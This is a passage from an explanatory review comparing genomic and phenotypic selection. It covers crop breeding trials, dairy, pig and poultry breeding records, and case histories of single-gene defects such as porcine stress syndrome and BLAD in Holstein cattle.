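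The genomic lead also grew less steadily than the yearly figures suggest. In the first August, a programming error led the genomic programme to use the same 12 plants as the phenotypic one, when the correct calculation would have selected only nine of those 12. The programmes were therefore identical until the first off-season round, which put genomic selection 5.5 percentage points ahead. Two years later the lead was 5.9 points. Over the second and third years, four rounds of genomic selection gained hardly more than two rounds of phenotypic selection.

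The team used DNA so that it could select in the off-season without waiting for measurements. The off-season rounds raised the index by 5.5 points in the first year and 0.6 in the second, but in the third year the index fell by 2.5. None of these changes alone differs reliably from zero, and in the last round disease killed nine of the 12 chosen plants, so the team had to use the next best. Still, the pattern is consistent with the prediction model losing accuracy.

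Weaker selection does not explain the pattern. Keeping 12 of 48 plants in the off-season gives a selection intensity of about 1.3, against 2.0 for keeping 12 of 192 in August. But bees pollinated the August plants before selection, so selection applied only to the mothers, which halves its effect. Off-season selection came before pollination and applied to both parents. At equal accuracy, the off-season rounds should have gained slightly more than the August ones.

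Yabe and colleagues did not measure seed yield per unit of land in the final populations, so the trial compares progress on the index, a stand-in for yield. They acknowledge that the relationship between the index and yield may have changed during selection.

### How the buckwheat predictions decayed

Each August the team tested the new model by leaving out one plant at a time and predicting its index from the others. The correlation between predicted and observed index was 0.46 in the first year, 0.10 in the second and 0.23 in the third. The first year's model predicted later plants less accurately than the updated models did, and in the second year it would have picked only one of the 12 plants that the updated model picked.

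The cause was probably the selection itself. Buckwheat markers were only weakly correlated with neighbouring DNA to begin with, so the model relied heavily on how closely plants were related. Breeding from only 12 plants every few months then changed both the correlations and the relationships. The effective population size, which is the number of randomly mating plants that would lose genetic variation at the same rate, fell from 279 to 29 in five rounds. In the fifth round, ten of the 12 chosen plants came from two mothers, and the other two plants shared a grandmother.

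Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.13 for stem length, which counts heavily in the index. It rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for the number of flower clusters and from 0.14 to 0.58 for thousand-seed weight, which hardly affects the index. Yabe and colleagues still recommend updating the model every year, and the lack of agreement between the old and new models supports that recommendation, but updating did not restore the accuracy they had started with.

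### More rounds in the same time

A trial on stem rust, a fungal disease of wheat, also gave genomic selection an extra round. Over two years, breeders ran two rounds of genomic selection alongside one round of phenotypic selection, selected equally strictly in both, and repeated the comparison in a second pair of populations. Resistance rose by 31% with genomic selection and by 42% with phenotypic selection, a difference well within the margin of error. In *Gains through selection for grain yield in a winter wheat breeding program*, Lozada, Ward and Carter (2020) summarise the trial as evidence that genomic selection can match phenotypic selection for rust resistance but may leave less genetic variation.

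Butoto, Brewer and Holland (2022), in *Empirical comparison of genomic and phenotypic selection for resistance to Fusarium*, found the same in maize. They bred for resistance to a fungus that rots the ears and contaminates the grain with the toxin fumonisin. Three generations of genomic selection took as long as two of phenotypic selection, and both programmes cut the rot and the toxin by about half. Variation in the genetic markers fell by 30% under genomic selection and 20% under phenotypic selection.

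As in buckwheat, the first genomic round achieved more than the later ones. *Genomic and Phenotypic Selection to Improve Resistance to Fusarium ear rot* (Butoto, 2021), an earlier thesis on the experiment, reports that genomic selection made faster progress during 2017, although the final populations were alike. The main obstacle was that the team could not get dense and consistent marker data quickly enough between generations, so lab work took up some of the time that genomic selection was supposed to save.

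Genomic selection showed its clearest advantage in maize under drought. The trial in *Genetic gains in grain yield through genomic selection* (2015) used eight populations, each from a cross between two parents, with 148 to 300 families per population. Breeders at CIMMYT, the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, measured the families at drought sites, crossed the best 10%, and then used predictions alone for the next two rounds of selection. They also improved the same starting material by conventional pedigree selection.

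According to a later summary in *Empirical Comparison of Tropical Maize Hybrids Selected Through Genomic and Phenotypic Selections* (Beyene, Gowda and colleagues, 2019), genomic selection added 0.086 tonnes per hectare per round under drought, and breeders can complete three rounds in a year. Hybrids from the third genomic round yielded 7.3% more than those from pedigree selection. Speed probably explains much of this advantage. Breeders can measure drought tolerance only by growing a crop through a dry season, so selecting plants without measuring it saves them more time than it saves a buckwheat breeder. Dairy breeders had even more to gain because they had to wait so long for daughters' records.

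### The same number of rounds

When both methods take the same time, any difference in gain has to come from how well they pick parents. Asoro, Newell and colleagues (2013) made such a comparison in *Genomic, Marker-Assisted, and Pedigree-BLUP Selection Methods* for β-glucan, an oat fibre that lowers cholesterol. They started from 446 North American oat lines and ran two rounds each of genomic, marker-assisted and phenotypic selection, with two populations per method. They measured the candidates in the field in all three programmes, so markers could only add to those measurements.

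Average β-glucan rose from 4.57 grams per 100 grams of grain to 6.80 with genomic selection, 6.82 with marker-assisted selection and 6.67 with phenotypic selection. The gains from the two marker-based methods were about 6% and 7% larger than the gain from phenotypic selection, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P < 0.08). The marker-based populations also produced 19 of the 20 best lines, compared with about 13 expected from their share of the plants. The averages may understate the difference, because all three methods chose from much the same plants in the first round, with only 20 different parents filling the 36 places.

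Genomic selection also kept more genetic variation than phenotypic selection in the oats, whereas it kept less in wheat and maize. This is probably because the phenotypic programme for oats used pedigrees, which do not distinguish between full siblings, so selection tended to favour whole families. The phenotypic programme in buckwheat avoided this problem by judging each plant only on its own measurements. Whether DNA data speeds up the loss of variation therefore depends partly on the selection method it replaces.

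In *Genomic selection performs similarly to phenotypic selection in barley* (2016), breeders took five sets of about 96 lines, picked the best 10% by genomic selection and the best 10% by phenotypic selection, and tested the picks again. Both methods reduced a fungal disease and its toxin by similar amounts, but neither raised yield significantly.

Gesteiro, Ordás and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic versus phenotypic selection to improve corn borer resistance and grain yield*, ran two rounds of selection in maize, with separate programmes for higher yield, shorter tunnels from stem-boring larvae, and both together. They also kept populations descended from randomly chosen lines as a control, which most of these trials lack. Keeping only 20 random lines out of 144 lowered yield from 5.4 to 4.3 tonnes per hectare through inbreeding. Without the control, this loss would have hidden any gains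 from selection.

Genomic selection for yield gained 0.63 tonnes per hectare per round relative to the random population, while phenotypic selection for yield produced no significant gain. But the genomic gain only made up for yield lost to inbreeding, and the population's final yield did not differ reliably from that of the original maize. Phenotypic selection also relied on poor measurements. In its second round, the breeders had pollinated the ears by hand, so they could not use ear weight and instead judged yield by eye on a scale from 1 to 9. If that is why it failed, the result fits the theory that markers help most where measurement is weak.

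Phenotypic selection for yield shortened the insect tunnels by about 4 cm per round, perhaps because good-looking ears grow on healthy plants. Genomic selection for both higher yield and shorter tunnels instead lengthened the tunnels by nearly as much.

### Savings in field plots

Genomic selection can also be worthwhile if it only matches phenotypic selection, provided that reading DNA costs less than growing and measuring plants. In *Development and Proof-of-Concept Application of Genome-Enabled Selection for Pea Grain Yield*, Annicchiarico, Nazzicari and colleagues (2020) trained a model on pea lines from three crosses between varieties. They selected one group of lines by predicted yield and another by measured yield, then grew both under severe drought in Italy. The genomically selected lines yielded 0.394 tonnes per hectare more than the parent varieties, and the phenotypically selected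 lines yielded 0.399 more. Both groups yielded more than two and a half times as much as the parents. Annicchiarico and colleagues infer that genomic selection would be somewhat more effective for the same money.

This tie comes from the Italian site, where the model worked best. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with yields there, 0.26 at a dry site in Morocco and 0.03 at a wetter one in Algeria. Annicchiarico and colleagues calculated that the genomic model would be about 31% less efficient for Morocco than measuring yield there directly. A breeder who wants peas for several climates would still need plots in each one.

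Beyene's team of maize breeders at CIMMYT in Kenya estimated how much money genomic selection saved. They started with 1,492 new inbred lines. They field-tested hybrids made from 855 of them, then used the results to predict the performance of the other 637 from DNA alone. They advanced 176 of the tested lines (the phenotypic group) and 172 of the predicted lines (the genomic group), crossed each with three partner lines and grew the hybrids at several sites. With enough water, the best 15% of hybrids averaged 9.4 tonnes per hectare in the phenotypic group and 9.1 in the genomic group. Under drought, they averaged 4.7 and 4.8.

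Testing all 1,492 lines would have cost about $134,000. Testing 855 of them and reading the DNA of all 1,492 cost about $92,000, or 32% less. Beyene and colleagues count only operating costs, and the saving would vary with local wages. The saving is also limited because the predictions for the untested lines relied on data from the 855 tested lines.

The comparison was slightly unfair to genomic selection because the team kept 27% of the predicted lines but only 21% of the tested ones. They also advanced no randomly chosen lines, so the trial is better evidence that the two methods performed alike than of how much gain either produced.

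The next table collects the main comparisons.

| Crop and trait | Genomic rounds | Phenotypic rounds | Genomic result | Phenotypic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckwheat, index of seven traits | 6 in three years | 3 in three years | +20.9% | +15.0% |
| Wheat, stem rust resistance | 2 in two years | 1 in two years | +31% | +42% |
| Maize, ear rot and toxin | 3 | 2 in the same time | about −50% | about −50% |
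| Maize, yield under drought | 3 | pedigree selection | 7.3% above phenotypic | |
| Oat, β-glucan (g per 100 g) | 2 | 2 | +2.23 | +2.10 |
| Maize, yield under insect attack (t/ha per round) | 2 | 2 | +0.63 | no significant gain |
| Pea, yield under drought (t/ha above parents) | 1 | 1 | +0.394 | +0.399 |
| Maize hybrids, watered yield of the best 15% (t/ha) | 1 | 1 | 9.1 | 9.4 |

### Selection on a few chosen markers

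Some of these trials also included marker-assisted selection. If knowing where important genes are speeds up progress, marker-assisted selection should have produced faster gains.

In oats, marker-assisted selection and genomic selection performed equally well, but the markers didn't behave as expected if they tracked real genes for β-glucan. Asoro and colleagues chose six markers, each of which explained about 1% of the variation in β-glucan, and estimated their effects again in each generation. One marker's effect went from +0.44 to −0.14 and back to +0.34. Marker-assisted selection also delayed flowering by more than three days in the second round, possibly because some of the markers lie near genes that control flowering time. Asoro and colleagues advise treating such markers as traits correlated with β-glucan, not as causes of it.

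In the peas, genomic selection was 18% more efficient than selection on markers for drought tolerance, though the difference was not statistically significant. In tropical maize under drought, marker-assisted selection gained 0.051 tonnes per hectare per round and genomic selection gained 0.086, but the two figures come from different sets of populations. Beyene and colleagues also cite a comparison within one temperate maize population, in which genomic selection had a 14% to 50% advantage for yield and stalk quality.

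Lozada and colleagues found that selecting on five markers improved yield in winter wheat less than phenotypic or genomic selection did. Their phenotypic result is less informative because they scored the chosen lines on the same harvest they had used to choose them, which favors phenotypic selection. When they checked the chosen lines in other environments, the gains were small or negative.

These results agree with the theory for traits that depend on many genes. But the breeders in these programmes knew only that certain markers were correlated with the trait in their data. No trial compared breeders who knew the causal variants with breeders who did not, so the crop experiments cannot show how much that knowledge would have helped.

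### How much weight the ties can bear

A trial that finds no significant difference between two methods does not show that they are equal. In the stem rust trial, genomic selection gained 31%, with a margin of 11 points, and phenotypic selection gained 42%, with a margin of 12. If those margins are standard errors, the data are compatible with phenotypic selection leading by about 40 points or genomic selection leading by about 20. Even the better designs had little replication, with two populations per method in the wheat and oat trials.

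These trials also ran for at most six rounds, whereas in the simulations the harm from lost variation took many generations to appear. The buckwheat and ear rot results suggest that genomic selection may slow down within a few rounds, but they cannot show whether phenotypic selection would eventually overtake it.

The two methods rarely had equal budgets, so comparing gains without costs can favour either one. Yabe and colleagues read thousands of markers in every plant of the genomic programme, and a phenotypic breeder with the same money could have grown more plants and selected more strictly. In the Kenyan trial, genomic selection was the cheaper method, and its breeders could have spent the savings on testing more lines.

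Publication bias may also distort these results. Most of these teams set out to develop genomic selection, and a team whose predictions failed might have dropped the project without writing it up. However, several teams reported a tie in the title or abstract, so journals evidently accept papers in which genomic selection does not outperform phenotypic selection. Any bias probably favors genomic selection, but it has not been strong enough to fill the literature with large advantages for it.

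Much of the newer work estimates the advantage of genomic selection instead of measuring it, so it does little to settle the question. In *Results from rapid-cycle recurrent genomic selection in spring bread wheat*, Dreisigacker, Pérez Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported consistent yield gains from rapid rounds of genomic selection, and said that practical tests of such schemes were still lacking in wheat and other crops. CSA News' *Can Plant Breeding Ignore Genomic Selection?* (2024) summarises an analysis of 14 datasets in which adding DNA data raised prediction accuracy by about 46% on average, but by almost nothing in some datasets. For white clover, *Genomic selection shows improved expected genetic gain over phenotypic selection* (2025) predicts at least 31% more gain per round if breeders use DNA to choose plants within the best families, instead of leaving that choice to chance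 as conventional selection among families does.

Breeders have adopted genomic selection without waiting for better trials of it. *Genomic prediction for grain yield and biotic stress resistance in field pea* (2026) describes its adoption by Australia's national field pea programme, where breeders can now choose parents as early as the second generation after a cross instead of waiting for advanced yield trials.

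## Livestock records before and after genomic selection

Livestock companies select among far more individuals than the crop trials did, and their decades of records show how fast a whole breed improved before and after breeders adopted DNA data. The weakness of this evidence is that the comparisons are mostly between one period and another, whereas the crop trials ran both methods at the same time.

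### Gains without DNA data

Researchers at the University of Alberta compared meat chickens from 1957, 1978 and 2005, and their results show how much breeders could achieve by measuring birds. They could make the comparison because nobody had selected the two older lines since those dates. Body weight rose from 0.9 to 4.2 kg, a little over 3% a year both before and after 1978, so progress had hardly slowed. The 2005 birds also ate about half as much per kilogram gained.

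Martin Zuidhof, who led the comparison, points out that chickens are unusually easy to improve. A hen can have about 120 offspring a year and a cock close to 1,000, while a cow may have one calf. Chicken breeders can therefore keep only the very best birds, and the next generation soon matures.

Dairy cattle therefore improved more slowly, but they still changed a great deal. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that the average US Holstein gave 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004, a rise of 79%, while fertility declined. To check how much of this was genetic, the University of Minnesota kept one group of Holsteins unselected from 1964 and managed it the same way as a group selected for milk. The unselected cows' yield stayed the same, and the selected cows followed the national trend. Cole gives management more credit in *How genomics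 transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* (2025), estimating that genetics accounts for about 60% of the rise in US Holsteins' protein yield since 1970.

### Why testing a bull took so long

In a progeny test, a breeding company collected semen from a bull about one year old, inseminated cows in many herds and waited nine months for the calves. His daughters needed about two years to grow up and calve, and most of another year to complete a lactation. The bull was about five by the time the company knew whether he was any good, and it still had to wait for his sons.

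Progeny testing was slow but very accurate. Obšteter, Jenko and Gorjanc (2021), in *Genomic Selection for Any Dairy Breeding Program via Optimized Investment*, consider a trait with a heritability of 0.25. If 100 bulls have 10,000 daughters between them, and farmers measure each daughter's milk ten times per lactation, the accuracy is 0.98. A DNA prediction for a calf with no records, using data from 10,000 cows measured equally often, has an accuracy of 0.76. The higher accuracy of progeny testing helps explain why farmers still buy semen from progeny-tested bulls, as eXtension's *Genomic Selection Has Changed Dairy Sire Selection* notes.

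The cost of progeny testing also limited how many bulls a company could try. Obšteter and colleagues simulated a small breeding programme that bred 45 bull calves a year from the best parents, progeny-tested eight of them and used four widely as sires. If a DNA test cost as much as recording one cow for a full lactation, the same programme could DNA-test 1,125 bull calves a year with the money saved by measuring each cow's milk once per lactation instead of 11 times. The genomic programmes they simulated achieved up to 143% more genetic gain than progeny testing on the same budget.

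*Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements* gives the long wait as one reason dairy breeders adopted genomic selection before other livestock breeders.

### US Holsteins after 2009

The United States published its first official genomic evaluations for Holsteins and Jerseys in January 2009. Within a few years, most inseminations used bulls that had no milking daughters, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022). The average age of parents fell on all four paths from parent to offspring. In the table, the figures for five years after adoption come from *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits*, and the rest from *Changes in genetic trends and herd statistics for dairy cattle* (Guinan, 2021).

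| Path | Before genomic selection | After five years | Bulls born in 2017, cows born in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 7.1 years | 3 years | 2.2 years |
| Mothers of bulls | 4.0 years | 3 years | 2.1 years |
| Fathers of cows | 6.9 years | 5 years | 4.0 years |
| Mothers of cows | 3.8 years | 3.6 years | 3.1 years |

The sum of the four generation intervals, the divisor in the breeder's equation, fell from 21.8 to 11.4 years. If each generation had improved by as much as before, this alone would have raised yearly gain by 91%.

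The gains in milk production were about this size. Guinan summarises a 2016 analysis of the national records, which found that yearly gains in production traits had increased by up to 100%. Breeders knew less about each young bull than they had about a proven one, so other changes must have made up for the lost accuracy. They could now choose from more bulls, and Johnsson notes that DNA tests on heifers made the selection of cows much more accurate.

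In the same 2016 analysis, yearly gain rose up to fourfold for traits with low heritability, such as fertility and productive life (how long a cow stays in the milking herd). The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which runs the US evaluations, also reports larger improvements in fertility, lifespan and udder health than in production. This fits the Lande-Thompson formula, since the heritability of the US fertility measure is only 0.04.

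But breeders had also begun to aim for these traits. US geneticists first published breeding values for productive life and udder health in 1994, and for fertility in 2003. Guinan finds that a trait often takes about six years to respond after it enters the national selection index, which ranks animals by overall economic merit. Udder health in Holstein bulls began to improve in 2000, nine years before the first genomic evaluations, and the trend did not visibly change after 2009. For fertility, a six-year delay from 2003 ends in 2009, so the new breeding goal and genomic selection would have taken effect at almost the same time.

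A fourfold increase can also be small in absolute terms if the earlier rate was close to zero. Guinan describes the improvement in Holstein bulls' fertility since 2008 as minor, and found that the average for cows had barely changed since 2010. In Jerseys, breeding values for fertility kept falling after genomic selection began.

### Three French breeds

Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, made a similar comparison in France with 7,017 bulls of three breeds. Some, born between 2005 and 2010, were progeny-tested. Companies marketed the others, born between 2012 and 2015, based on their DNA. For each period, the team measured how quickly the bulls' scores rose on a national index of production, health and body shape. They also measured inbreeding as the share of the genome in long stretches where a bull's two copies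 are identical, which usually means both came from the same ancestor.

| Breed | Index points gained per year, before and after | Increase in yearly gain | Generation interval divided by | Yearly rise in inbreeding (percentage points), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 3.25, 4.89 | 50% | 1.7 | 0.17, 0.08 |
| Normande | 3.42, 5.85 | 71% | 1.9 | 0.12, 0.14 |
| Holstein | 7.77, 10.31 | 33% | 2.0 | 0.08, 0.55 |

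If each generation had gained as much as before, the shorter intervals would have raised yearly gain by 70%, 90% and 100%. The actual increases were smaller, so the bulls probably gained less per generation, at least in Holsteins. For the other two breeds, the shortfall may not be real, because the table gives intervals for bulls born in 2015. Generations were still getting shorter then, so the average interval over the whole period was longer. Doublet and colleagues suggest that the breeds may differ because they have different indexes and breeding goals.

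The estimates are also less precise than they look. Given the standard errors, the true increase could be anywhere from about 7% to 94% in Montbéliarde and from 22% to 43% in Holsteins. Before genomic selection began, researchers had forecast increases of 70% to 108%.

### Inbreeding

The largest drawback of genomic selection in the French study was a rise in inbreeding among Holsteins. Inbreeding reduces genetic variation and makes an animal more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful variant. Holstein inbreeding had been rising by 0.08 percentage points a year, but under genomic selection it rose by 0.55 points a year. Pedigree records gave a similar figure of 0.49.

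Halving the generation interval would alone have doubled the yearly rate of inbreeding, but the rate rose almost sevenfold because inbreeding per generation also increased, from 0.39% to 1.36%. Guidelines from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations set the acceptable limit at 1% per generation. Doublet and colleagues suspect that breeders relied too heavily on a few elite bulls, mostly from the United States, which became the grandfathers of many later bulls.

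The other two breeds had the same technology, and their inbreeding measured from DNA did not rise significantly. In Normande, the rate measured from pedigrees increased but stayed below the recommended limit. Doublet and colleagues think the difference may lie in how breeders used the bulls, such as whether they imported foreign bulls or limited the number of inseminations per bull.

DNA data can even slow inbreeding. As in the oat trial, markers distinguish between full siblings, so breeders are less likely to select whole families. Markers also show how much DNA a bull and a cow actually share, so farmers can avoid mating close relatives more precisely than a pedigree allows.

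Holstein inbreeding followed much the same course in North America as in France. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports an increase from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016, about 0.6 percentage points a year. US Jersey breeders did better by one measure. Guinan found that Jersey bulls born in 2017 were less inbred according to their DNA (7.2%) than according to their pedigrees (8.9%), and attributes the difference to the breed association's use of genomic selection.

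### Pigs and poultry

Pig and chicken breeders had much less waiting time to cut. Their animals mature quickly, and breeders can weigh both sexes before choosing parents. *Application of Genetic, Genomic and Biological Pathways*, a review of feed efficiency in pigs, says that dairy breeders benefited mainly from shorter generations and pig breeders mainly from more accurate selection.

Johnsson reports that genomic data raised selection accuracy in poultry by 20% to more than 50%. The 50% rise in accuracy for several pig traits would produce 50% more gain per year if nothing else changed, which is a large improvement but smaller than the doubling in Holsteins.

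As in cattle, the benefit depends on how much breeders already know. *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* gives figures for broilers and turkeys at Aviagen, the company behind the 2005 chicken line. DNA data made selection 7% to 22% more accurate for growth and meat yield, which the company can measure directly on the candidates, sometimes with CT scans. The increase was 17% to 34% for reproductive traits. The company chooses young hens before they lay eggs, and pedigrees cannot distinguish between sisters at that stage.

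*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* reports that the poultry company Hendrix Genetics ran genomic selection and pedigree-based selection side by side in three lines of laying hens. Genomic selection produced between 21% and 62% more improvement, depending on the line. Testing both methods at the same time avoids most of the problems of comparing different periods.

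Breeders of laying hens can also gain from shorter generations, because cocks don't lay eggs and hens take months to show how well they lay. The same review projects that selecting chicks at hatching would allow two generations a year instead of one every two years, making progress four times as fast even without better accuracy. The two-year starting point seems too long, however. Sitzenstock, Ytournel and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program*, put the interval in a typical conventional programme at 14.5 months. From that starting point, two generations a year would make progress about 2.4 times as fast.

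Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, had the more modest aim of halving the generation interval and doubling the yearly gain without increasing inbreeding per year. In their simulation, genomic selection achieved this with 75% fewer birds reared and 82% fewer measured. A poultry company could therefore take part of the benefit as lower costs, like the maize breeders who saved on field plots.

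### Dairy cattle since 2023

More recent studies confirm that US dairy cattle are improving faster, but they disagree about how much. Milk SA's *Changes in genetic trends in US dairy cattle*, a summary of the 2023 journal article that grew out of Guinan's thesis, reports that yearly gain rose by up to 192% for Holsteins and Jerseys. Cole reports that the yearly gain of Holstein bulls almost doubled for protein and rose by about 50% for fat. Doublet and colleagues cite earlier studies that found increases of 81% for protein and 111% for fat in US Holstein cows. The size of the increase seems to depend a good deal on which animals and years researchers compare.

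Farmers have taken up DNA testing widely, though Cole recalls that many geneticists had assumed only breeding companies would be interested. Cole counts more than 10 million animals' DNA profiles in the US database, about 93% of them from females. Farmers use the results to decide which heifers should produce the next generation of dairy cows. They can inseminate those heifers with semen sorted to produce daughters and use beef semen on the rest.

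Breeders cannot speed up improvement much more by shortening generations. Hoard's Dairyman's *Generation intervals in the age of genomics* reports that fathers aged 1.5 years are becoming common, and that most Holstein bulls now have mothers that had never calved before. Cole considers further reductions unlikely without advanced laboratory methods. Breeders can keep their current pace, but to speed up again they will need more accurate predictions or stricter selection.

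### What else changed around 2009

Genetic improvement in US dairy cattle was already accelerating before genomic selection began. Wiggans and Carrillo track net merit, an index that expresses a bull's genetic value in dollars of lifetime profit. Among Holstein bulls entering service, it rose by an average of $13 a year from 2000 to 2004, $40 a year from 2005 to 2009, and $85 a year from 2011. Since the yearly gain had already tripled before genomic selection, some of its later doubling might have happened without it.

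Reproductive technology also improved. Companies have sold increasing amounts of sex-sorted semen since 2006, and embryo transfer lets a valuable cow have more calves than she could carry herself. The contribution of these methods is hard to separate from that of genomic selection, because some of them are worth much more when combined with DNA data. For example, breeders can now collect eggs from a heifer calf, but they would have little reason to if they couldn't judge her genetic merit. Similarly, breeders can afford to consider larger pools of candidate bulls because DNA tests are cheap.

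Breeds that adopted genomic selection later offer a rough comparison. Ayrshires got official genomic evaluations in 2013 and Guernseys in 2016. In Milk SA's summary, the fathers of bulls averaged 5.1 years old in Ayrshires and 4.3 in Guernseys, but only 2.2 in Holsteins. Breeders of all three could buy the same reproductive technology, so DNA data probably explains much of the difference, although the smaller breeds also have fewer animals and less money. But Guinan found that Ayrshires' gains in milk production accelerated in 2009, four years before their official evaluations. Guinan attributes this to farmers already testing the best Ayrshire bulls, though something else could have been speeding up progress in every breed.

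Another problem is that researchers measure the gains by comparing estimated breeding values, which come from the same evaluation system that breeders use to select animals. Wiggans and Carrillo warn that the US method may be biased, because its first step ignores that breeders have already selected animals on their DNA. But the improvement also shows up in actual performance. Cole cites a 2024 study of US heifers in which farmers' actual gains sometimes exceeded the predictions.

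Even a perfect before-and-after comparison would only show that genomic selection beat progeny testing. Breeders could also have shortened generations without DNA data, by selecting young bulls on pedigree alone. They would have chosen much less accurately, but the dairy records cannot show how much of the gain in speed this lower accuracy would have cancelled out.

None of the gains required breeders to know what any gene does. The designers of the US system chose some of its 78,964 markers because they lie near genes of particular interest, but the calculation does not depend on what those genes do. Breeders use knowledge of individual genes for a separate task, avoiding inherited defects.

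Farmers must keep measuring their animals because marker predictions lose accuracy over the generations. Wiggans and Carrillo describe efforts to slow this loss by finding markers closer to the causal variants, or the variants themselves. Meanwhile, breeders have extended the statistical method to traits that few farms can record. Measuring how much each cow eats is expensive, so only a small group of cows has feed records. Since 2020, the US system has used those records to predict feed efficiency for every animal with a DNA test.

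## Case histories of single genes and of unwanted side effects

Genomic selection sped up breeding without revealing what any gene does. Less often, breeders solved a problem because someone had found a particular gene, or at least the stretch of DNA containing it. Most of these problems were diseases or defects, and several were hard to select against by measuring animals because carriers looked healthy.

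### Stress deaths in pigs

In the 1970s pig farmers in many countries were losing animals that suddenly overheated, went rigid and died. OMIA's *Malignant hyperthermia in Sus scrofa (pig)*, an entry in a database of inherited animal traits, lists transport, hot weather and mating among the triggers. The disorder also turned the meat pale, soft and watery. Breeders had partly caused the problem by selecting strongly for leanness, which is associated with susceptibility.

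Breeders could already test for the condition without DNA data by letting pigs breathe halothane, an anaesthetic, and seeing which ones stiffened. But the condition is recessive, so a pig needs two copies of the faulty gene to be susceptible. A pig with one copy usually tested negative but passed that copy on to half its offspring. The test also misjudged about 5% of pigs.

In 1991 a Canadian team traced the condition to a single changed letter in RYR1, the gene for a channel that releases calcium inside muscle. The team studied human genetics and wanted to know why some people die of the same reaction under anaesthesia. They used pigs because other researchers had already mapped the condition in pigs. *Identification of a mutation in porcine ryanodine receptor associated with malignant hyperthermia* reported the change in five lean, heavily muscled breeds, which probably inherited it from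 a common ancestor.

A laboratory can detect one copy of the changed letter as easily as two, so breeders could now identify carriers. According to OMIA, they removed the harmful version from most of the world's pig populations in about ten years. *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome* reports that, at one time, half of the pigs arriving dead or dying at packing plants carried at least one copy. By 2006, about 5% of dead and non-ambulatory pigs did.

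That is a fall in the share of cases caused by one gene, not necessarily in deaths. Dead, injured and exhausted pigs still cost US producers more than $50 million a year by the same paper's estimate, and many pigs with a normal RYR1 gene still react to halothane. The paper traces one such syndrome to the gene for dystrophin, a muscle protein. The DNA test made one cause rare, but discovering that there were others required continued observation of the pigs.

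### An immune defect in Holstein cattle

Calves with two copies of the BLAD defect die of ordinary infections because their white blood cells cannot leave the bloodstream. To a farmer, these deaths look much like any other deaths from infection. The defect had been in the breed since at least 1952, when the carrier bull Osborndale Ivanhoe was born, but veterinary researchers identified it only in 1989. OMIA's *Leukocyte adhesion deficiency, type I in Bos taurus (taurine cattle)* explains that here too the candidate gene came from human medicine, as researchers found the mutation by sequencing the gene behind the same disorder in people.

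A DNA test became available in 1991. Powell, Norman and Cowan report in *Relationship of Bovine Leukocyte Adhesion Deficiency with Genetic Merit for Performance Traits* that 24.2% of tested US Holstein bulls born in 1988 were carriers. Among those born in 1991, the figure was 0.3%, and it stayed at or below that level.

Deaths among affected calves would have taken far longer to do this. If 24% of animals carry one copy, the faulty version makes up 12% of all copies of the gene. Most of those copies are in healthy carriers, so with random mating, calf deaths would take about eight generations to halve that share. At the generation intervals dairy breeders had before genomic selection, that is about 45 years.

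The fall was less complete than the figures suggest. Companies often discarded carrier bulls without reporting the result, and Powell and colleagues point out that the figures reflect which bulls the companies chose to progeny-test. Many cows still carried the defect.

Performance records could also easily have led breeders to conclude, wrongly, that the defect improved production. In January 1995 the 44 carrier bulls still in service had better average breeding values for milk, fat and protein than the other bulls, because the defect had spread through a few popular families that breeders valued for other reasons, above all that of Carlin-M Ivanhoe Bell. Powell and colleagues therefore compared each bull's daughters with what his parents' merit predicted. By that measure carriers were slightly worse for milk (by 18 kg, well within the margin of error) and for protein (by 0.9 kg, a statistically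 significant difference), so breeders could exclude them without losing production.

### Calves that were never born

Some recessive defects kill the embryo, so the farmer sees no sick calf, only a cow that seems not to have conceived, which is common anyway. In 2011 geneticists at the US Department of Agriculture found a way to detect such defects in healthy animals. *Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle* describes how they used the DNA profiles collected for genomic selection to look for *haplotypes*, blocks of neighbouring markers inherited together, that many living animals had one copy of but none had two.

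The clearest example came from 5,288 Jerseys, of which 23.4% carried one particular haplotype. With random mating, 5.5% of matings would pair two carriers, and a quarter of their calves should inherit two copies. By that calculation, 72 animals in the sample should have had two copies, but none did.

The search produced 11 candidates in three breeds, which the geneticists checked against more than 15 million insemination records. When a carrier bull is mated to the daughter of another carrier bull, one embryo in eight should inherit two copies. Holstein cows conceived at 31% of inseminations, so a lethal defect should lower the rate in such matings by about 3.9 percentage points. For five of the 11 candidates, conception fell by 3.0 to 3.7 points. The other six showed no comparable loss, perhaps because of chance or errors in the marker map. The geneticists found the candidates in DNA data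 but needed performance records to tell which were real defects.

At that stage the geneticists knew only where in the genome the defects were, not which genes were involved or how the embryos died. Farmers could avoid mating two carriers without that knowledge. Wiggans and Carrillo report that the US system now covers 27 recessive conditions, and that researchers have since identified the causal variant in many of them.

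But the benefit to the average herd is small. A defect that 5% of animals carry kills about one embryo in 1,600. US geneticists advised farmers to avoid risky matings but not to select directly against carriers, since ordinary fertility scores already reflect the lost embryos. Carriers therefore remain common in some breeds. *Evidence of selection against recessive defects* (Norman, Null and VanRaden, 2022) reports that 18.5% to 19.9% of Ayrshires still carried each of two known haplotypes in 2021, only slightly fewer than in 2011.

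### Virus resistance in salmon

Infectious pancreatic necrosis, or IPN, is a viral disease that kills farmed salmon both as fry and after their transfer to the sea. Breeders used to measure resistance by infecting some fish from each family and counting the survivors. Moen, Baranski and colleagues (2009) explain in *Confirmation and fine-mapping of a major QTL for resistance* that infected fish cannot be used for breeding. Breeders could therefore pick the best families but could not tell which of the uninfected siblings were resistant, so they used only half of the genetic variation.

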